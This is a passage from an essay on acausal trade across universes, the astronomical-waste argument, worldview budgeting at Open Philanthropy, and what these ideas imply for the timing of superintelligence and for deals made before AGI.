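
The critic made an exception for acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. LessWrong's wiki article *Acausal Trade* (2025) gives an example with two agents. One mainly needs time to achieve its goal and the other mainly needs space, but each might find itself in a universe rich in what the other needs. Each could then do little for its own goal but a great deal for the other's. If they can predict each other well, each does best by helping on condition that the other would do the same. Planning to cheat at the last moment doesn't work, because the other agent would predict that too.

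Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argued that agents who think alike can cooperate without detailed predictions. Suppose 20 people must each either take $5 or give $2 to each of the others, without communicating. Taking the money pays more whatever the others do, but everyone gets $5 if all take and $38 if all give. Someone who knows the others reason the same way can treat their own choice as evidence of what the rest will choose, and so should give. Oesterheld extended this to agents in distant universes, and concluded that they should all pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. Dai considered this a special case of acausal trade. A commenter on Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) concluded that a person's own values should guide their actions "only to a very minor degree", since they are one sample among countless others.

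Dai's critic reached a similar view by thinking about prices. People deciding how many hours to work think about what their output sells for, and not much about whether they want it themselves. If acausal trade works, the same applies to galaxies. Suppose you value a galaxy here at 1 and one in a larger universe at 100. If someone there would give you half a galaxy in return for letting them use yours as they wish, your galaxy is worth 50 to you.

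The terms of trade depend on the wishes of everyone who controls resources in any universe, and some of them may care a great deal about universes like ours. The critic concluded that we should consider this much wider range of preferences, not just those in our own moral parliaments, which makes it harder to justify caring much less about small universes. The market argument also weakens the case for the 2014 trade. A's delegates gave up their votes in the small universe because they had little use for them. If control of a small universe can be traded for influence in large ones, they would ask for much more.

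Dai objected that the critic was taking acausal trade for granted. Dai didn't think it much more likely to work than the other routes, and was writing for people who had never considered influencing other universes. As far as Dai could tell from their public writing, these included even Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill, both known for their work on the far future. Dai therefore compared each route with the good people could do by creating worthwhile lives in this universe. That is a reasonable starting point for such readers, but it doesn't answer the market argument for anyone who gives acausal trade a fair chance of working. For them, what humanity stands to lose includes whatever it could gain by trading our universe's resources.

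### The debate in 2026

In March 2026, Zach Stein-Perlman posted a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on LessWrong estimating that the universe has room for at least 10^58 human lives. He later added that this number has little bearing on how much people should care about the far future, because of acausal trade and similar kinds of cooperation. Another commenter said they would probably rather live in a much smaller universe if it were also much simpler, because simplicity might put them in a better position to trade.

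Dai replied with a link to the 2014 post and described often feeling relieved, on hearing bad news, that we don't live in a much bigger or richer universe, then worrying about what the news implies for universes like that. The relief makes sense if less is at stake here. But if civilisations in those universes resemble ours, our failures are evidence that they are failing too, with much more to lose, so there is also reason to worry.

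A month later, Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Universes can specialize*, developed the market argument. Suppose we want widgets, and our universe can make either 10 widgets or 200 diamonds. People in another universe want diamonds, but their universe can make either 1,000 widgets or 100 diamonds. If everyone makes what they want, we get 10 widgets and they get 100 diamonds. If each universe makes what it is relatively good at, there are 1,000 widgets and 200 diamonds, and everyone is better off by their own standards. Stein-Perlman concluded that if acausal cooperation works, our descendants will fill most of our universe with whatever it is best suited to producing, whether or not they value that themselves.

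He doubted that a market was quite the right comparison, and thought that everyone might instead adopt a shared set of goals, much as Oesterheld proposed. Small universes might mostly serve unusual preferences, such as a wish for one whole universe to be arranged in a particular way. He also listed deals that would look good from behind a veil of ignorance. One of these, a general form of Dai's 2014 trade, gives people more power in futures where more turns out to be at stake by their own values. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the specialists he consulted, thought that people who work on acausal trade already accepted the main claim. Emery Cooper, another specialist, found it plausible that universes with different laws of physics should specialise, but also expected a large role for compromise goods that satisfy several sets of values at once.

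Readers asked how anyone gains from goods that can never reach them. Stein-Perlman replied that the argument is for people who, like him, care what happens in other universes. When they asked how he knew such universes exist, he said he was busy and had nothing remarkable to add. A participant in the discussion of Ebtekar's *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* (2025) had raised the same doubt, saying that Tegmark's picture "isn't a given" and that there is no point in serving the wishes of beings who don't exist. This is a serious gap in the argument, though Oesterheld's version needs only one universe large enough to contain many civilisations that never meet.

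One reader of Stein-Perlman's post argued that our choices can't change what other universes produce, so anything we make for their sake is a pure loss. Stein-Perlman answered that our descendants could simulate other universes and cooperate only with inhabitants who cooperate, while those inhabitants did the same to them. The decision to cooperate would then determine both what our descendants do and what good predictors expect them to do. The reader was not persuaded, and predicted that societies willing to make such sacrifices would be very rare. People who think only the causal effects of a choice matter will side with the reader, while those who accept updateless decision theory will find Stein-Perlman's answer natural.

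It is also unclear how we could learn what beings in other universes want. One commenter said we would have to simulate whole civilisations, and that there would be nothing to trade if most minds end up with similar values. Stein-Perlman agreed that trade would be pointless in that case, but declined to defend its feasibility in detail. He said that people who have thought about the question tend to believe in acausal cooperation, and another commenter replied that it would be more useful to hear their arguments than their names.

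*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a March 2026 LessWrong post, defends acausal trades as ordinary bets on weak evidence. For example, leaving an apple in a certain place could be worthwhile if you had good reason to think that the descendants of a lost civilisation would give $50 to your favourite charity whenever someone did so, even though you would never meet them or see the donation. Commenters replied that for every civilisation that wants the apple there, another may want the opposite, much as Pascal's wager gives no reason to worship one possible god over another. One added that there are far too many possible partners for even a superintelligence to model.

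These replies are convincing against anyone who acts today on behalf of one imagined partner. They are less convincing against Stein-Perlman's proposal to wait for mature technology and consider many partners together. Our descendants wouldn't need to model every civilisation, because they could model a sample. But to sample universes fairly, they would need to know how much weight to give each kind, and Dai and the critic had already failed to agree on this question of measure.

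## What the views imply for work on existential risk and AI

Grantmakers have to decide how much to spend on existential risk before people agree on how to weigh universes. A researcher at one large foundation arrived at an argument very close to Dai's while working on that decision.

### Budgets for rival worldviews

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) divides its money among what it calls worldviews, which combine moral beliefs with beliefs about what kinds of evidence to trust. Under the longtermist worldview, a grant's value depends on how much it improves the distant future. Under the two near-termist worldviews, it depends mainly on effects over the next few decades, counting only humans in one and animals as well in the other. If the foundation scored every grant in a single unit, such as lives improved per dollar, nearly all the money would probably go to the longtermist worldview,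 because the future could contain so many lives.

In 2018 Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's executive director, suggested treating the worldviews as separate people who can make deals. The longtermists might get extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turned out to be above some level, and the near-termists might if it turned out to be very low. Karnofsky also proposed "fairness agreements", which would honour deals the worldviews would have made before investigating the question. He expected these to favour longtermism, because if powerful AI is coming soon and few other donors are working on its risks, the chances to improve the distant future are better than anyone would have guessed in advance.

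Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation, pointed out that the same device could work against longtermism. In a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she said that the difficulty is choosing how much the worldviews know when they bargain. Humanity could reach a huge number of stars, but there could have been infinitely many. If the worldviews bargained at the start of the universe, she said, the longtermist one should "give away all of its influence in all of the smaller worlds" in exchange for the most influence where there are the most stars. Later in the interview she said "almost all" of its influence in "almost all" of the worlds, using the phrase in the mathematical sense of roughly all but one.

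Cotra didn't want to reduce the longtermist budget to zero on these grounds. She suggested that fairness agreements might govern about a quarter of the money, and that only some of that quarter should depend on a bargain at the beginning of time. If the longtermists started with a third of the total and lost their whole share of that quarter, they would still have 25% of the total. But thinking about this and other strange consequences, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation, made her less willing to commit fully to astronomical waste and more sympathetic to people who refuse to follow the reasoning even that far.

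Cotra may well have reached the argument independently of Dai. When someone asked her for further reading on fairness agreements, she had no citation ready and mentioned the related method of rescaling moral theories.

### When the trading stops

In a written discussion after the interview, a listener asked Cotra whether her argument requires the expected size of the universe to be infinite. She said it does, or more precisely that it requires the expected amount of value one can affect to be infinite. The listener had proposed measuring this amount by dividing a universe's total value by the number of civilisations competing for it. Cotra doubted this measure, because each civilisation in a crowded universe might still have infinite influence, for example through acausal trade.

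The table shows why the condition matters, using universes of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It compares a case where each size is half as likely as the one before with a case where each is a third as likely. Each contribution is the size multiplied by its probability.

| Size | Probability (halving) | Contribution | Probability (falling to a third) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
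| 2 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.222 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.074 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| All larger sizes | 0.063 | infinite | 0.012 | 0.40 |

The contributions add up to infinity in the first case and to 2 in the second. Cotra compared her argument to the St. Petersburg paradox, a gamble structured like the first case. Most plays pay little, but the average payout is infinite.

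Suppose longtermists have half the influence in every universe, and near-termists offer to trade their own half in all universes above a certain size for the longtermists' half in all the smaller ones. In the first case, longtermists should accept whatever the cutoff, even if they get only one extra percentage point in the larger universes, because they give up something finite for something infinite. In the second case, if longtermists give up their influence in universes of size 1, they lose 0.33 and gain 0.67, so they accept. If they give up sizes 1 and 2 together, they lose 0.56 and gain only 0.44, so they refuse. The trading stops there because the near-termists have nothing more to offer.

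A finite expectation therefore blocks Cotra's extreme conclusion, but it doesn't guarantee that longtermists keep their influence in a universe like ours. Dai's example has two possible universe sizes, so its expectation is finite, but the trade still goes ahead because the larger universe accounts for nearly all the expected value. Someone who wants to avoid Dai's conclusion this way has to argue that universes much larger than ours never accounted for most of what was at stake. A total utilitarian who puts a fairly low limit on value could argue that, but it would be much harder for one who counts every life equally, wherever it is lived.

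### If the trade binds

People who honour the trade no longer give weight to the lives that could one day fill the galaxies. They still have good reason to prevent existential catastrophes, because most of these would kill everyone now alive. A threat such as an engineered pandemic has no benefits to weigh against its danger, so the trade changes how much they should spend on preventing it, but they should still try to prevent it. AI is different because it could also save a great many of the people alive today.

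Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when existing people should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compared their position to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. Bostrom assumed that people have 40 years left on average without it. If everyone instead had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect some 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it as long as the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

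(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. On Bostrom's figures, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait. If the risk from launching is 20%, waiting a year lowers life expectancy by about 28 years (2.5% × 80% × 1,400 years), minus the one year lived while waiting. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years, which justifies a delay of about six months. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, for total utilitarians, the same reduction justified a delay of more than 10 million years.

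In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses very fast, and pointless if it progresses very slowly. Caring less about the distant future generally favours waiting longer, while giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner. Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommended developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

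In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called support for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and counted Bostrom's paper as an example of it. Bostrom has said he doesn't endorse the paper's view as a complete account of what to do. The paper leaves out future generations, simulations, acausal trade and unusual decision theories, so it doesn't discuss anything like Dai's trade. In a reply to readers, Bostrom suggested that concern for existing people might be one caucus in a moral parliament. He also told a critic that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that calling it an acceptable risk would be misleading.

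Someone who honours Dai's trade therefore doesn't have to favour rapid AI development. Whether they do depends on which of their other moral views receive the votes. A view that counts existing people's years of life favours fairly short delays. A view that forbids gambling with people's lives without their consent could rule out launching even at a risk far below 97%. Bostrom acknowledged that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, but his life-year calculation leaves these wishes out.

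### If our universe's resources have other uses

Dai's 2018 argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* implies a different set of priorities for total utilitarians. Our descendants can search for richer universes, or trade our universe's resources with people elsewhere, only if they survive and still control those resources. Preventing existential catastrophe therefore remains the first task.

Safety still matters far more than speed, as in Bostrom's 2003 argument. But it would no longer be obvious that our descendants should fill the galaxies with happy people as soon as they can. If using them for computers or goods for trade would be worth more, committing early to one use could waste much of the value. That is a reason to keep large decisions about space reversible for as long as possible.

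A LessWrong user who reviewed Dai's post some years later thought that humanity should leave trying to affect other universes to vastly more capable minds that could be confident in their philosophy. The reviewer suggested that, for now, becoming better at philosophy may be among humanity's most important goals.

### Dai's case for philosophically competent AI

Dai had drawn much the same lesson from the risk that our descendants will reason badly about larger universes, and saw advanced AI as the best foreseeable opportunity to improve humanity's philosophical judgement. For that purpose, Dai wants AI whose philosophical competence grows along with its other abilities, so that it can correct its users. AI that shares its users' values and defers to them isn't enough, because if they are wrong about what their values imply, it will help them act on the mistake.

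In November 2025 Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of AI safety problems that Dai had tried to make easier for others to understand. The possibility of influencing vastly larger universes is third among the philosophical problems, after probability theory and decision theory. Dai wrote that most people neglected philosophical competence in AI because its importance was still hard for them to see. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Dai argued that explaining obscure problems is more important than trying to solve them, because a solution to one is unlikely to reach the AI that companies release. Dai also argued that solving the problems everyone already understands brings powerful AI closer.

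One reader doubted that the problem of larger universes was urgent. The reader argued that people don't need to solve it before they build aligned AI, and that if nobody has found a clear story of how a problem leads to catastrophe after years of discussion, it probably won't cause one. The first point is partly right, and Dai himself plans to leave the question to wiser successors. But it depends on aligned AI helping people think better before they do anything irreversible, and Dai worries that it may not. An AI that is excellent at engineering but mediocre at philosophy could help people commit the resources of many galaxies long before they understand what they are giving up.

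In practice, teaching AI to do philosophy could also make it more powerful in general, because the skills involved, such as reasoning precisely and noticing one's own confusion, are useful for almost everything. In the discussion of *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai agreed that this was a major risk. Dai added that there may be too little time to make AI much better at philosophy, and that people could gain false confidence because it is easier to make AI look competent than to make it competent. Dai's first choice is therefore to pause or stop AI development, with work on philosophical competence as part of the fallback plan. Dai thinks humanity will have to solve the problem eventually, but would prefer to try when people are much smarter on average and know more about how philosophical reasoning works.

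That could take generations, which would be terrible for the existing people in Bostrom's paper. The disagreement would remain even if engineers learned to control AI perfectly. Bostrom's existing people would then have no reason to wait, but Dai still would, because people in full control of a superintelligence can make philosophical mistakes with it.

Another commenter objected that AI companies wouldn't use a solution even if philosophers gave them one, because they build what the market rewards. Dai shared the worry and thought governments would have to override the market through regulation, bans and international agreements.

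### Making such deals from now on

In his 2014 post, Dai also asked whether people should start trading influence across possible universes while they are still uncertain. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers a similar question about the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. The essay doesn't mention Dai in its main text or appendix. Insurance and the veil of ignorance are familiar ideas, so the resemblance isn't evidence that Dai influenced the essay.

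Many people think that humanity should put off lasting decisions until it has had time to reflect with the help of advanced AI. Forethought replies that some good deals are possible only while the outcome is unknown, just as an insurer will cover a house against a lightning strike only before it happens.

Some of these deals concern how large the total stock of resources will be. In one example, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the total is large and 10 if it is small, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Every extra unit is worth the same to Annie, while Bob cares much more about avoiding poverty than about becoming very rich. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she agrees to give him 8 if it is small. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66. Bob valued his original gamble as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and he values the new one as much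 as a guaranteed 35.5. If the total is small, though, Annie has only 2 units left, which puts her in much the same position as Tom in Dai's story.

Forethought also calculated how much someone like Annie can gain from trading. Suppose she thinks resources do 100 times as much good if a moral theory with a 10% chance of being correct is vindicated. By selling everything she would own if it isn't vindicated, she can raise her expected impact about ninefold at fair prices. Even if resources did 10^100 times as much good, she could raise it only tenfold, because the limit is one divided by the probability of the outcome she cares about. The same limit applies to Dai's bargain. At even odds and fair prices, those who care about astronomical waste can at most double what they expect to achieve, however big the large universe is, and in return they lose everything in the small one.

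Waiting to make an agreement to share resources reduces the gains from it. Forethought imagined two great powers, each with an even chance of dominating the other and taking 10,000 units of future resources. Both are cautious enough that an agreement to share leaves 9,800 units beyond what they would need to accept it. Once one side has a 99% chance of winning, that surplus falls to 879 units.

Enforcement is the first obstacle. No court can compel a great power to honour a deal once that power is strong enough to take everything. Courts can bind individuals, but people would often be promising wealth they don't yet own, and in most common-law countries a contract generally can't sign away income from a future contract. If governments auctioned rights to stars or sunlight, people could set money aside now as a stake. If governments instead gave those rights to every citizen or kept them publicly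 owned, private deals would be much harder to arrange.

Forethought mainly worries that people will make huge commitments before they are wise enough, and may later realise that these were foolish even given what they knew at the time, not just unlucky. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal, letting a judge or an AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise from the start, and limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their claim on future resources. On balance, it favours allowing some early deals, beginning with the safest.

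A foundation can avoid most of the enforcement problem because the same donors fund every worldview. Cotra suggested that Open Philanthropy could agree in advance to give longtermists more money if AI risk turned out to be larger or easier to reduce than expected. It could make a similar agreement about dark energy. Supporters of the losing worldview would still have a strong motive to ask for an exception, especially if a new threat appeared just as their budget fell. The donors would therefore need to decide beforehand which emergencies would justify one.

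An individual has nobody to enforce a deal between their own moral views, but they can easily limit how much of each view's influence they stake. With a 10% limit, their concern for astronomical waste would keep at least 90% of its influence if the universe turned out to be small, but would get much less in return if the universe turned out to be large.
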